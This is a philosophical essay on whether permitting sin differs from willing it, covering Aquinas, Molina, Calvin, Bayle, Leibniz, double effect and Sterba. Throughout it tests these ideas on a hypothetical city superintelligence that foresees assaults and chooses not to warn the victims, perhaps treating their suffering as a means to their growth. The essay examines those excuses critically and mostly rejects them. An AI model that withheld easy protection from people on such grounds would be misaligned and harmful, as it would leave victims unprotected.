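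## What does it mean to say that God permits sin without willing it?

The man in *R v Miller* needed only to call for help. The God of Christian theology could stop any crime with less effort, yet theologians have nearly always held that only the criminal is guilty. They usually say that God permits sin without willing it. To defend this claim, they must show both that permitting a sin differs from willing it and that God does nothing wrong in permitting it, and an argument for the first may not support the second.

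### Willing to permit

Theologians did not excuse God on the grounds that preventing sin would burden him. In *The Enchiridion*, his handbook of Christian belief from around 421, Augustine wrote that an omnipotent God can "as easily refuse to permit" what he does not want as produce what he does. He also wrote that nothing happens unless God either allows it or causes it (CCEL translation), and a few chapters later that God's permission is "not unwilling but willing" (IntraText version).

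A human ruler may unwillingly permit a crime because he lacks the soldiers to stop it. Augustine's God is omnipotent, so he does not have this excuse, and neither does the superintelligence in the city. Augustine instead argues that God permits evil only as a just judgment, and that because God is good, he would not allow it unless he could bring good out of it. Any agent that is less than omnipotent would find this standard hard to meet. The superintelligence could pay for a victim's treatment and perhaps learn how to look after the next one better, but it could not make a murder turn out well for the person who died.

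If God permits sin willingly, "permit" can look like a polite word for "will". Thomas Aquinas, a Dominican friar of the thirteenth century, took up this worry in CCEL's *Whether God wills evils*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae*. One objection he considers runs as follows. Either evil exists or it doesn't, so God must will one or the other. He can't will that evil not exist, because evil does exist and his will never fails. So he wills that it exist. Aquinas replies that the two statements about God's will are not contradictories, since both can be false. Let $W(p)$ mean that God wills a sin to happen and $W(\neg p)$ that he wills it not to happen. What contradicts $W(p)$ is $\neg W(p)$, and God's position is

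$$\neg W(p) \;\wedge\; \neg W(\neg p) \;\wedge\; W(m)$$

where $m$ stands for God's own permitting of the sin. A teacher who leaves two pupils to settle a quarrel is in much the same position. She hasn't decided that they will go on quarrelling, or that they will stop, but she has decided to stay out of it.

She may still wish that they would stop, and Aquinas allows for this too. He distinguishes what someone wills antecedently, considering a thing by itself, from what they will consequently, after taking all the circumstances into account. In *Summa Theologiae*, he writes that a just judge wills antecedently that everyone should live, and consequently that the murderer should hang.

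The logic is sound, but it shows only that one can will neither a sin nor its absence. That description fits the teacher who stays out of the quarrel, whether she is being wise or lazy, and it fits a superintelligence that has decided not to interfere and isn't hoping for assaults. Aquinas makes the further claim that God's permitting evil is good.

Some theologians before Aquinas had said that God does not will evil but does will that evil be done, because its being done serves a good end. Augustine comes close to this view when he writes that it is good that evil things exist as well as good ones. Aquinas objects that evil serves good only by accident, since the tyrants who persecuted the martyrs did not intend to display the martyrs' patience. He holds that God's permission of sin is good, while the sin itself remains bad in every respect.

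Aquinas also treats sin differently from other evils. On his view, God wills the decay of living things by willing the order of nature, and wills punishment by willing justice, much as a lion seeks food and kills a stag to get it. But God does not will sin even as the accompaniment of some good, because sin is a falling away from God's own goodness, which he wills more than any other good. So permission in this strict sense covers wrongs such as assaults, and theologians need a different account of natural evils such as earthquakes.

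### The helmsman

Aquinas relies on a rule about omissions to show that God is not to blame for sin. In CCEL's *Whether there can be voluntariness without any act*, he explains how something can come from the will of someone who does nothing. A ship can be wrecked because the helmsman stopped steering, but we attribute the wreck to him only if he could and should have steered. If he was unable to steer, or nobody had entrusted him with the helm, we don't attribute it to him, even if it happened because he was away.

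In New Advent's *Question 79. The external causes of sin*, another part of the *Summa*, Aquinas applies the rule to God. One person can cause another's sin directly, by inclining his will towards it, or indirectly, by failing to prevent it. God sometimes withholds help that would have prevented a sin. Aquinas denies that this makes God even an indirect cause, because God withholds the help according to his wisdom and justice. He compares this to a pilot, who causes a wreck by not steering only if he is "able and bound to steer".

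An omnipotent God can always prevent a sin, so whether he is to blame for permitting it depends on whether he was obliged to prevent it, which is the point in dispute. Someone who asks whether God should have stopped a murder learns nothing from the reply that the murder counts against God only if he should have stopped it. Aquinas can say more because he believes he has already established, on other grounds, that God is perfectly wise and just, and he can infer from this that God's omissions are innocent. We can't make the same inference about a superintelligence, because its goodness is in doubt and its conduct is much of our evidence on the question.

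The helmsman example suggests that someone who was never given the job has no duty to act. The superintelligence might say that the city put it in charge of the traffic lights and left assaults to the police. But few people think a passer-by is excused from rescuing a child in a pond because nobody appointed her to look after the child. Aquinas also cites a passage from Ezekiel in which God holds a watchman answerable for the death of a wicked man he failed to warn. The watchman had been appointed, but his duty required only that he speak. If the city gave the superintelligence access to its cameras, it came close to appointing it as a watchman.

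The superintelligence also could not deny that its inaction was voluntary. Aquinas thinks an omission can be voluntary even when a person merely fails to will an action, and an agent that announces a refusal goes further by willing not to act.

### Cooperating in the act

Most medieval and early modern theologians held that God acts together with created things in everything they do, so he does not stand back even from what he permits. This doctrine is called concurrence, or concurrentism. Its defenders often illustrated it with the story in the book of Daniel of three young men who walk unharmed in a furnace. On their account, God only had to stop cooperating with the fire to protect the men, without shielding them or putting out the flames.

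This doctrine sharpens the puzzle that Lim and Kulesa discuss about a God who is never idle. A bystander has to act to prevent a stabbing, but God would only have to stop contributing to the arm's movement, and he has to keep contributing to permit the stabbing. The resulting difficulty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the holiness problem, is how God can remain holy while cooperating in every murder.

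Aquinas divides a sin into an act and a defect. When a man with a crooked leg limps, the power that moves his leg causes all the movement, and the crookedness causes the limp. In the same way, God causes the act of sin as far as it is an act, and the person's free will causes its departure from right order. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz offers a similar picture in his *Theodicy* (1710). Boats with different cargoes drift down the same river, and the heavily laden ones go more slowly. The current causes their motion, and the inertia of their cargo causes their slowness.

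Comparisons of this kind work best for failures, such as carelessness. A well-aimed stab is not a slow or crooked version of some better movement. Everything the victim suffers comes from the movement itself, which on this view is God's as well as the killer's. A human accomplice could not clear himself by saying he had supplied some of the force behind the knife but none of the wickedness. The division between act and defect may explain why only the killer is called a sinner, but not why it is permissible for God to help.

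Luis de Molina, the Jesuit whose idea of middle knowledge Loke borrows, saw that the defence needed more. In the thirty-second disputation of his book *Concordia*, a chapter translated by Alfred Freddoso, he argues that God's cooperation is general. God acts alongside the created cause, not on it, and his contribution leaves open what kind of action will follow. His cooperation with a fire differs from his cooperation with a horse only because fires differ from horses. Similarly, when a person acts, the person's choice makes the action just or shameful. Molina insists that there is only one action, which comes wholly from God and wholly from the creature, but he thinks that some words apply to it only as the creature's. For example, God cooperates when a horse sees, but only the horse sees. In the same way, God cooperates when a person sins, but only the person sins.

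Molina then compares God to a smith who makes swords. Nobody blames the smith for what bad customers do, because a sword is equally fit for good and bad uses. But Molina himself raises the objection that we do blame a smith who hands a sword to someone he knows will probably misuse it, and God always knows how creatures will use their freedom. Molina replies that God is the Lord of all, who tests free creatures and gives them eternal life if they use their freedom well and just punishment if they don't. God therefore has no obligation to prevent their sins, whereas natural law requires human beings to prevent their neighbours' sins when they can appropriately do so, and to take no part in them.

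Despite his account of concurrence, Molina's defence ultimately depends on God having no duty to prevent sin, as Aquinas's did with the pilot. Molina says explicitly that God has no such duty because he made people, tests them and will judge them. Some modern philosophers of religion also deny that God has obligations of this kind. The superintelligence is not in that position, since people built it, nobody has asked it to test them and it has no eternal life to offer. It also can't excuse itself on the grounds that its services can be used for good or ill, because on Molina's view a human supplier who knows what is coming can still be at fault.

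Domingo Báñez, a Dominican and Molina's chief opponent, thought that this account made God's action depend on his creatures. He held that God's influence comes first and acts on the created cause itself, moving the will so that it infallibly but freely chooses a particular act. His followers called this physical premotion. On this view, when someone sins, God moves him to the act but does not give him the further help that would have kept the act from being defective. Molina's side objected that this makes God the author of sin, while Báñez's side objected that Molina made God's knowledge and grace depend on what people choose. The dispute went to Rome, where Pope Paul V ended the hearings in 1607 without deciding it.

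They also disagreed about middle knowledge, and Leibniz retells the example they used. In the Bible, David asks God whether the people of Keilah would hand him over if Saul besieged the town. God says they would, so David leaves, and the siege never happens. Báñez's side asked what there was for God to know about a free choice that nobody made, unless God's own decrees had settled what it would be.

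On Molina's account, it makes sense to say that God allows a theft, because God's contribution leaves open whether the person steals. It makes much less sense on Báñez's account, because God moves the will to this particular act, and only the help God does not give is an omission. Quinn, who looks at an agent's most direct contribution, would presumably say that God's contribution to the act was an action.

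### Permission at Trent and in Calvin

The Council of Trent, which the Catholic Church called in response to the Reformation, limited what Catholic theologians could say in this argument. In 1547 it condemned anyone who says that God works evil deeds as he works good ones, properly and of himself and not merely by permission, so that Judas's betrayal is as much God's own work as Paul's calling. Molina and Báñez both believed that God cooperates in every act, including Judas's, so they had to apply "merely by permission" to the sin and not to the act.

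The Protestant reformer John Calvin rejected bare permission. In his *Institutes of the Christian Religion* he complains that it makes God a spectator in a watchtower, waiting to see what people will do. He thinks the Bible teaches otherwise. Raiders steal Job's camels at Satan's prompting, and Job says that the Lord has taken them away. Absalom commits a crime by sleeping with his father David's concubines, and God had told David that God himself would bring this about. Calvin asks why we should say that God permits something unless he wills it, and he quotes Augustine's remark that God permits willingly.

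Calvin still denied that God is the author of sin. The raiders wanted Job's property, Satan wanted Job to despair, and God wanted to exercise Job's patience. All of them took part in the same event, and Calvin judges each by his aim. He adds that God's will is the standard of justice, so no higher law could condemn it. This defence depends on a good aim and the absence of any law above the agent, rather than on omission. Hardly anyone would accept a machine's will as the standard of justice. But Calvin's question about aims is a hard one for the superintelligence, which foresaw the assaults, could easily have stopped them and decided not to.

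Calvin seems wrong to suggest that an agent who permits a sin he could easily prevent must will it. Suppose a Catholic priest learns in confession that a man plans to rob a shop. One telephone call would be enough to warn the shopkeeper, but the priest has a strict duty to keep the secret. Because he is silent out of duty, his silence doesn't express a wish for the robbery, and he may hate the thought of it. Without such a duty, his silence would be harder to explain except by indifference or a wish for the robbery to succeed.

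### The mother and the ball

By the late seventeenth century, the churches had been accusing one another of making God the author of sin for more than a hundred years. In *Theodicy and Toleration in Bayle's Dictionary*, Hickson (2013) describes how Pierre Bayle, a French Protestant exile in the Netherlands, viewed this quarrel. Catholics accused Luther and Calvin, Lutherans accused Calvin, and Jesuits accused the followers of the Catholic bishop Jansenius. Bayle's fellow exile Pierre Jurieu had already argued that everybody should stop making the charge because nobody could fully answer it.

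In his *Historical and Critical Dictionary* (1697), Bayle imagines debates between Christians and Manicheans, members of an ancient sect who traced good and evil to two separate first principles. The Christians win while the argument is about which idea of God is most coherent, but they lose once it turns to what people experience, such as prisons, hospitals and ruined cities. Bayle concludes that reason alone cannot answer the Manichean objections and that Christians should appeal to scripture instead.

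One of Bayle's examples is very close to the case of the city. Any good mother who had let her daughters go to a ball, he writes, would change her mind if she learned for certain that they would be seduced there. If she let them go anyway, after urging them to be virtuous and threatening to disown them if they were not, people would conclude that she loved neither her daughters nor virtue. She might say that she didn't want to restrict their freedom or seem to distrust them, but he thinks nobody would accept this.

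The mother's exhortations and threats stand for God's commandments and punishments. She would give up almost nothing by keeping the girls at home, she has no conflicting duty, and as their mother she certainly has a duty to them. A modern reader may think that grown women should decide for themselves which balls to attend, but she could at least tell them what she knows. The superintelligence is in a worse position than the mother in one respect, because she can say that her daughters chose to go, while the people attacked in the city made no such choice.

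Bayle uses another comparison against people who say that God permits sin to display his wisdom in dealing with it. He says this is like a father who lets his children break their legs so that he can show the whole town how well he sets bones. Augustine's view that God permits evil because he can bring good out of it faces a similar objection, since a good father who can set bones still tries to stop his children from breaking them. Augustine would have to say that the good could not have come about in any other way.

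### An officer who could be at every post

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Bayle*, Bayle moved Leibniz to write the *Theodicy*. Leibniz adopts the distinction between God's antecedent and consequent will and explains it by analogy with mechanics. God's antecedent will tends towards every good considered separately, and so tends to exclude every sin. His consequent will is the final decision that results from all these tendencies together, as several forces on one body combine into a single motion. God therefore wills the good antecedently and the best consequently. He never wills sin, but he permits it when the best whole contains it.

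For Leibniz, an agent may permit someone else's sin only if that sin is a certain consequence of an indispensable duty. He gives the example of an officer guarding an important post in time of danger. Two soldiers of the garrison are quarrelling in the town and want to kill each other, but the officer must not leave his post to stop them. Leibniz also holds human beings to the Pauline principle, that one must not do evil so that good may come of it, and extends it to permitting evil. He disapproves of a queen who commits or even permits a crime on the pretext of saving the state, because the crime is certain and the danger to the state is open to question.

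The officer loses nothing by leaving his post, unless someone punishes him for it. He stays because he has a duty to guard the gate, which conflicts with stopping the fight only because he can't be in two places at once. If he could, he would have to do both. God is everywhere, and the superintelligence can warn a victim on the far side of the city without neglecting anything else, so the example, taken literally, excuses neither of them.

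In Leibniz's full theory, God chooses among infinitely many possible worlds as wholes. If the best world contains the soldiers' quarrel, God can't remove the quarrel without choosing a worse world and failing in what he owes to his own wisdom and goodness. The officer faces a conflict because he has only one body, but more power would not remove God's conflict, because the goods involved cannot all exist together. To defend God's permitting a particular crime in this way, one has to believe that the crime belongs to the best world, and Leibniz doesn't claim to see how it does. He argues that we know too little of the universe to judge, just as someone who looked at a single broken bone could not judge the design of the whole animal.

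Several of Leibniz's shorter replies to Bayle depend on more ordinary limits of time, money and attention. Bayle had argued that to permit an evil one could prevent is not to care whether it happens. Leibniz answers that a state at war will rarely stop to repair its coinage, though it is not indifferent to bad coins. This refutes Bayle's general claim, but the coinage has to wait because ministers have limited time and money. Bayle had also described a true benefactor, who helps at once when he can do so "without causing any inconvenience to himself". Leibniz objects that Bayle is thinking of a mother, guardian or tutor, with little else to look after, whereas God takes care of the universe. A mother of ten may reasonably miss something that a mother of one would notice. But having much to look after excuses only an agent with limited attention, and Leibniz does not believe that God's attention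 is limited.

Leibniz admits that God could have given everyone happiness promptly and easily, if we consider his power alone. "But should he?" he asks, and he answers that since God has not done so, he must have had to act differently. This is reasonable for someone already certain that God is perfectly good, but anyone else still needs an explanation for the inaction. Similarly, if the officer had spent the night at home in bed, his friends might say that such an excellent officer must have had a reason. They might even be right if he had a long record of good service, but a court martial would still want to hear the reason.

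Bayle and Leibniz agree about more than their tone suggests. Another of Bayle's maxims is that permitting an evil is excusable only when remedying it would introduce a greater one. Leibniz accepts this maxim but denies that it counts against God, because for God to choose anything less than the best would be the greater evil. He also accepts, with changes of wording, Bayle's view of using other people's free choices. Suppose gunpowder could choose whether to ignite, and someone knew it would choose to ignite at eight in the morning. If he put a flame to it at eight, he would be as much the cause of the explosion as if the powder had no choice. By this reasoning, an agent that arranged for an attacker to meet his victim could not excuse itself by pointing to the attacker's freedom, though Loke's test seemed to allow that excuse.

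Under the maxim both men accept, the superintelligence has to name the greater evil that stopping an assault would introduce, which is especially difficult when a warning would be enough. It can't say that it was needed elsewhere, because it can be at every post. If it had promised to keep everything it saw to itself, it might have a duty like the priest's, which no increase in power would remove. It might also claim, like Leibniz's God, to have judged that things go best on the whole if the assaults happen. But Leibniz lets God reason this way because nothing is open to question for God. The superintelligence's forecasts could be excellent and still be wrong about something as large as the future of a city, so it would be bound by the rule Leibniz applies to the queen.

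## Does the doctrine of double effect excuse harm that is foreseen and permitted?

The superintelligence could say that it foresees the assaults but doesn't want them. The doctrine of double effect addresses harms of this kind. Philosophers usually trace it to Thomas Aquinas's *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense*, another article of the *Summa Theologiae*. Augustine had held that a private person may not kill even to save his own life. Aquinas answers that a single act can have two effects, only one of which the agent intends. A man who fights off an attacker intends to save his own life and doesn't intend the attacker's death. For Aquinas, the agent's intention determines what kind of act it is, so the man's act is self-defence rather than murder. But if he uses more violence than he needs, he acts unlawfully, even though he still intends only to save himself.

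In this example the person who dies is an attacker. Weiss (2017) argues that Aquinas thought it unlawful to cause the foreseeable death of an innocent person, even unintentionally. If Weiss is right, Aquinas would have rejected the most famous modern uses of the doctrine, in which the dead are bystanders. The people attacked in the city are also innocent, though the superintelligence fails to save them rather than attacking them itself.

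### The four conditions

Later Catholic writers turned the idea into a list of conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* reproduces the version in the *New Catholic Encyclopedia*, which has four:

1. The act itself is good, or at least morally neutral.
2. The agent does not will the bad effect, though he may permit it. If he could get the good effect without the bad one, he should.
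3. The good effect comes from the act itself. If it came about through the harm, the agent would be pursuing something good by bad means.
4. The good effect is desirable enough to make up for the bad one.

In traditional Catholic ethics, the ban on intending an innocent person's death is absolute. Secular versions of the doctrine of double effect usually claim only that an intended harm needs a stronger justification than an equal harm that the agent merely foresees.

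The doctrine does not excuse every unintended harm, though people sometimes read it that way. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. She intends only to relieve the pain, but nobody would excuse her, because relief from kidney stones is not worth a death and she could have relieved the pain without killing the patient. The superintelligence may be sincere when it says it doesn't want the assaults, but this satisfies only the first half of the second condition.

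Peter Cataldo, whom the encyclopedia cites, reports that Catholic writers applying the fourth condition also consider how certain the bad effect is and how strongly the agent is obliged to prevent it. The superintelligence is nearly certain about each assault. Whether it is obliged to prevent them is the question in dispute, so the doctrine can't show by itself that the superintelligence may stand by.

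### Two bombers

The standard illustration of the doctrine compares two pilots in a just war. One bombs a munitions factory, foreseeing that the explosion will kill civilians nearby. The other bombs civilians to frighten the enemy into surrendering. Both raids are equally certain to kill the same number of people, yet many people think that the first may be permissible and the second is not. If all the civilians were away that night, the factory raid would still succeed, but the terror raid would fail.

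Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, points out that an intention also shapes an agent's other plans. If the pilots' army is considering a troop movement that would alert the enemy and lead it to evacuate the civilians, the terror bomber has a reason to oppose the movement. The other pilot has no such reason, and he should welcome the movement if he regrets the deaths.

It is hard to say exactly what the terror bomber intends. Jonathan Bennett argued that he only needs the civilians to seem dead until the war is over, and that his plan would still work if they came back to life afterwards. In Foot's example, a fat man blocks the only exit from a flooding cave, and the explorers trapped inside blow him up with dynamite, saying that they merely wanted him out of the way. She thought that defenders of the doctrine would rightly reject this plea but would struggle to say where to draw the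 line. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, warns that if agents intend only what their plans strictly need, the traditional doctrine becomes "limitlessly permissive".

In a companion to his article on doing and allowing, Quinn tries to avoid having to decide whether the terror bomber intends the civilians to die or only to appear dead. He distinguishes direct from indirect agency. In direct agency, the agent deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves his purpose, and that involvement harms them. In indirect agency, he either intends no such involvement or intends something that doesn't contribute to the harm. The terror bomber's agency is direct in either case, because he intends his bombs to fall on the civilians, this serves his purpose, and it kills them. Quinn thinks direct agency is harder to justify because the agent presumes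 that the victims are available for his purposes. This reason is close to Quinn's argument that a person's body must not belong to the community.

Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, object that this definition covers some fairly innocent people. In their example, Jack wants to ask Mary out without Sam watching, so he gets Sam to leave the library by lying about some music at the coffeehouse. A drunk driver kills Sam on the way there. Jack has wronged Sam slightly and used him for his own purposes, and Sam has died as a result, but Jack is nothing like a terror bomber. This is a good objection to Quinn's wording, though counting only harms that the agent foresees might meet it. That change would not help the superintelligence, since it foresees the assaults.

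### Intending a harm by doing nothing

Someone can also intend a harm that they merely allow, as Jones did when he watched his cousin drown. Quinn compares two cases that differ in whether the allowed harm is intended. In both, a new and deadly disease has appeared, and there aren't enough resources to treat everybody. In the first case, doctors treat the patients who are easiest to cure and leave the stubborn cases untreated. In the second, doctors leave the stubborn cases untreated in order to study how the disease develops, and expect to do as much good in the long run. The untreated patients haven't consented in either case. The second group of doctors seems to behave worse, although both groups only allow deaths. The first group would be glad if the untreated patients recovered on their own, but the second would lose its experiment.

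The same test applies to the city. Suppose the superintelligence foresees that a man will attack a woman on her way home, and says nothing. Would its purpose still be achieved if he slipped on the ice and she got home unhurt?

Perhaps it wanted her to grow, for example by becoming braver or more compassionate through what she suffered. Its purpose would then fail if she escaped, so the assault is a means. Hurting someone as a means to her own good isn't always objectionable. Surgeons amputate limbs and dentists probe sore teeth, but their patients have normally agreed to it, and the woman has not.

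Perhaps the superintelligence wanted other people to learn, so that her neighbours would find out which streets were dangerous or start looking out for one another. This purpose would probably fail too if she escaped, so the assault is again a means. This purpose is harder to defend than the first, because she suffers and others benefit. In Quinn's terms, the superintelligence treats her as available for its purposes, much as the second group of doctors treats its patients.

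Or perhaps it wanted to respect the attacker's choice. The man has chosen and tried to act, so this purpose doesn't fail when he slips. Her injuries would have contributed nothing to that purpose, so they would be a side effect. Only this reason seems able to satisfy the third condition.

In *Divine Intentions and the Problem of Evil* (2018), Mooney distinguishes accounts of why God permits evil in which God seems to use evil as a means from those in which evil is a by-product of something good. The first group includes John Hick and Trent Dougherty's proposal that suffering produces virtues, and Richard Swinburne's that natural evils give people knowledge and opportunities for serious moral choices. Plantinga's free will defence belongs to the second.

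### Acting because of an effect

The superintelligence could combine these reasons, saying that it stands by out of respect for people's choices but would intervene if victims rarely recovered or neighbours never helped them. The good effects of the assaults would then be part of why it stands by, and it would need to explain why it isn't using the assaults to produce them.

Frances Kamm has an example, quoted by Kulesa, that might help the doctrine. A woman wants to give a party so that she and her friends can have fun. She knows it will leave a big mess, and she would not give the party if she had to clean up alone, but she foresees that her friends will feel indebted and help. She gives the party partly *because* they will feel indebted, but not *in order to* make them feel indebted. Kamm calls the principle she draws from such cases the doctrine of triple effect, since it adds this kind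 of effect to those an agent intends and those she merely foresees.

If nobody helped the host clean up, she would be annoyed, but the party would still have achieved its purpose. Her friends' help only removes an objection to holding it. So if the superintelligence is like the host, its main reason for standing by has to be respect for choice, and a neighbour's kindness can only make up for part of the damage. Its behaviour might show whether this is true. Suppose the citizens organised a scheme to walk one another home, and assaults became rare. An agent that stood by only out of respect for choice would have no reason to mind. If the superintelligence discouraged the scheme because people were no longer learning enough, it would be acting to produce the lessons.

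Mark Murphy has used a similar idea to defend God. He argues that someone who intends an evil, even as a means, makes it something that must happen for the action to succeed. He thinks such an action is defective, so an absolutely perfect being would never perform it. A perfect being could still make use of evils that occur for other reasons, as the host makes use of her friends' gratitude. Murphy also holds that a perfect being has reasons that would justify helping its creatures but don't require it to. God may therefore permit evils that he may not intend. Murphy's claim about reasons concerns what perfection involves, and nobody has a comparable reason to think that a machine may choose whether to help people.

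Mooney finds Murphy's argument against intending evil persuasive but doubts that most explanations of evil can be understood as God "making use" of it. If God permits suffering for the sake of the virtues it produces, he isn't just using suffering that would have happened anyway. Mooney proposes instead that an agent can foresee the means to his end without intending them. When you raise your hand, you intend only to raise it, even if you know how your muscles and nerves bring that about. In the same way, God might intend a good world as a whole without intending the evils that help to make it good.

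To support this, Mooney imagines that God offers him a choice of several lives. The best one includes a serious car accident, from which he recovers. He chooses that life, and it seems right to say he accepts the accident without intending it. But the accident in this example is only a drawback. If that life were the best one because of the patience he would learn in hospital, and he chose it for that reason, it would be much less natural to say he merely put up with the accident.

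A general could abuse Mooney's idea by choosing one of several complete war plans because only that plan includes a terror raid that will end the war quickly, then saying that he intends only the plan as a whole. Mooney could answer that the general has to order the raid, whereas God only has to will the world and the rest follows, as muscles contract when someone raises a hand. The superintelligence seems closer to the general, because it knows about each assault beforehand and could stop any one of them without changing anything else in its plans.

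### Does intention decide whether an act is permissible?

Judith Jarvis Thomson thought the doctrine was wrong to make permissibility depend on the agent's intention. She imagined a pilot deciding whether he may drop his bombs, and found it absurd that he should settle the matter by asking what his intention would be. He should look at the target, the people near it and what the raid would achieve. T. M. Scanlon reached a similar conclusion, and thinks people confuse whether an act is permissible with whether the agent decided well.

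The rescuer who may leave George in the fire to save Fred and Frieda illustrates the objection. Suppose she hates George and saves the other two only because he will then die. Her reason is vile, but she should still save them. Reibetanz (1998), in *A problem for the doctrine of double effect*, makes a related objection to Quinn, that people can do some plainly permissible acts for the reasons he finds objectionable. Uwe Steinhoff adds that pairs of cases such as the two bombers differ in more than intention, and that he sees no difference in permissibility when all else is equal.

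In one experiment, Joshua Knobe told people about a company chairman who starts a programme purely for profit, knowing that it will affect the environment. When the effect was harmful, 82% said that the chairman had brought it about intentionally. When it was beneficial, only 23% said so, although the chairman cared equally little in both stories. Anyone who already thinks that the superintelligence behaves badly may therefore be too quick to say that it intends the assaults.

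*Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Moschella 2023) is the most thorough recent reply to the critics. Moschella argues that the doctrine makes sense only as part of a wider theory, in which some kinds of action are always wrong and the agent's intention determines which kind an action is. One of her reasons is that people shape their characters by what they choose. A spy who kills his girlfriend to protect his secret makes himself a killer, even if he regrets it, but accepting a death as a side effect doesn't commit him in the same way. This argument explains why intentions matter to what sort of agent someone is, which Thomson and Scanlon could accept. It also gives people a practical reason to care about the superintelligence's intentions, because an agent that wanted the assaults might also hinder the police.

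Another of Moschella's reasons is that nobody can avoid all unintended damage. If she stays at home to work on a paper, she misses dinner with her friends and may hurt their feelings. Whatever people choose, they neglect something else worth caring about, so nobody could obey a strict ban on unintended damage. But she attributes much of this to a scarcity of time and resources, and the superintelligence can send a warning without neglecting anything. It would still have to choose between goods that conflict, as safety and privacy sometimes do.

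Thomson and Scanlon argue that a bad intention can't make an otherwise permissible act wrong. If they are right, a good intention can't make a wrong omission permissible either. Whether or not they are right, the superintelligence needs a reason strong enough to justify leaving the woman to be attacked.

### A less harmful way

The second half of the second condition, that an agent who can get the good without the harm should do so, is the most difficult part of the doctrine for a powerful agent. Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), made this more demanding by arguing that soldiers who foresee civilian deaths must try to reduce them and accept risks to themselves in doing so. One of his examples is the Free French airmen who bombed targets in occupied France during the Second World War. They flew low, which was more dangerous for them but made them less likely to hit civilians.

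It is hard to say how much danger Walzer can ask soldiers to accept, because too much would keep them from carrying out the mission. No such limit applies to the superintelligence. Its position is like that of an airman who could fly low in perfect safety. If he bombed from high up anyway, hardly anyone would believe that he regretted the deaths.

The doctrine can also stop excusing a harm once the agent is able to avoid it. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes doctors who hasten a dying patient's death by giving drugs for pain. This might once have been justified, when doctors' methods were crude. Doctors can now adjust doses well enough to control pain without this risk, so the old justification fails, even though a modern doctor may have exactly the same intention as her predecessor. Thomas Cavanaugh, interviewed in the Social Trends Institute's *How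 is Double Effect Applied*, says the doctrine is for difficult circumstances that people sometimes find themselves in through no fault of their own, where they can't achieve something good without also bringing about something bad. An agent will usually face fewer such circumstances as it becomes more capable.

If the superintelligence allows the assault so that the woman can grow, it has to show that she could not grow otherwise. Most brave people have never been assaulted. Forgiveness seems a better example because it requires a wrong, but if the man slips on the ice and the assault fails, she can still forgive him for trying. If the superintelligence wants her neighbours to learn something, it could tell them. The doctors who left their patients untreated were at least seeking knowledge they lacked, whereas the superintelligence already knows which street is dangerous and when.

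It is harder, but not impossible, to respect the attacker's choice in another way. *Evil and Divine Power* (2021) discusses an example from James Sterba, who also argues that the Pauline principle binds God. In 1998 Matthew Shepard died after his attackers drove him from a bar to a remote place, where they robbed, beat and tortured him. Sterba asks why God could not have given their car a flat tyre before it left the car park. The men would still have chosen to attack Shepard and taken the first steps, and would have lost only the freedom to complete the attack.

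A defender of the superintelligence could reply that respecting the man's choice means letting him succeed, not just letting him take the first step. But his success in hurting the woman is the same event as her injury, so an agent that aims at his success is aiming at her injury. Moschella allows that an effect can be unintended even if the agent can't separate it from what he intends, as when a soldier throws himself on a grenade intending to muffle the blast and not to die. The soldier's death, however, is at least a different event from the muffling.

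The more promising reply is that the good at stake is people's real power to help or harm one another. If every attack failed, people would soon notice, and deciding not to attack somebody would no longer mean much. On this view, the superintelligence wants people to have this power but doesn't want anybody to use it for an assault. The injuries are then like road deaths, which contribute nothing to the good of travel, though no city has yet managed to have travel without them. The second condition might be satisfied here, because even an agent that could prevent every assault without any sacrifice would remove people's power by doing so.

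The superintelligence could still prevent many assaults. People would keep plenty of power over one another if it stopped only murders, or warned only those who had asked for warnings. A city that can't abolish road deaths must still repair its brakes and set speed limits, and by the same standard the superintelligence must take measures to reduce assaults. The fourth condition requires that the good be great enough to justify permitting the assaults that remain. Moschella's theory also includes a rule of fairness against arbitrarily putting one person's good ahead of another's. Drivers and pedestrians mostly share the benefits and dangers of the roads, since most people are both. But most people never attack anybody, so a power to commit assaults is worth much less to them, and some of them are seriously injured when others use it.

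## Must an agent that can easily prevent grave wrongs prevent them?

James Sterba asked why God could not have given Matthew Shepard's killers a flat tyre. He thinks that an agent who can prevent a murder that easily has a duty to do so, and in *Is a Good God Logically Possible?* (2019) he argues from this duty that God does not exist. J. L. Mackie had tried to show in 1955 that God's existence is logically incompatible with evil. Sterba writes in *Forty Contributors* (2023) that most philosophers gave up on proofs of this kind after Plantinga replied to Mackie, and that atheists began to argue instead that evil makes God's existence unlikely. Sterba thinks that Mackie chose the wrong moral principles and that moral and political philosophy offers better ones.

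### From doing evil to permitting it

Sterba starts from the Pauline principle against doing evil for the sake of good. Ekstrom (2021) reports in *God, Moral Requirements, and the Limits of Freedom* that Sterba allows exceptions for evils that are trivial, easy to repair, or the only way to prevent far greater harm to innocent people. He then extends the principle to permitting evil. Flannagan (2022), in *Is Theism Incompatible with the Pauline Principle?*, quotes the passage that best supports this step. In it, parents let their children suffer a brutal assault so that somebody else can develop his character by comforting them, or so that the children can learn to forgive. Hardly anyone would accept this justification, and Sterba infers that if it is always wrong for us to act this way, it is wrong for God too.

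The example is persuasive partly because parents have special duties. But if a passer-by could have stopped the assault by shouting, and kept quiet for the same reason, his reason would be no better. The example doesn't show that permitting an evil is as hard to justify as doing it, and Sterba doesn't need it to. Foot's judge permits five deaths because he could prevent them only by killing an innocent man. Sterba's requirement to prevent evil does not apply to him, since it holds only when prevention violates nobody's rights.

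People who allow a harm can often appeal to the exception for preventing a greater one. If a trolley will kill either one person or five, and nobody can stop it, letting the one die may be the only way to save the others. Mooney's *The Non-Consequentialist Argument from Evil* credits Sterba with the point that an omnipotent being lacks the limitations that force people into such dilemmas. God could save all six. The superintelligence in the city is not omnipotent and might have to choose between two victims who both needed the only patrol car nearby, but a shortage of patrol cars would not explain why it sends no warnings.

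Sterba sums up the duties he derives from the principle in three requirements, which in outline are:

1. Prevent the significant, and especially the horrendous, consequences of immoral acts, as needed, when this is easy and violates nobody's rights.
2. Do not permit such consequences just to give people goods that they would morally prefer not to have.
3. Do not permit such consequences to give people goods to which they have no right, when there are countless unobjectionable ways of providing those goods.

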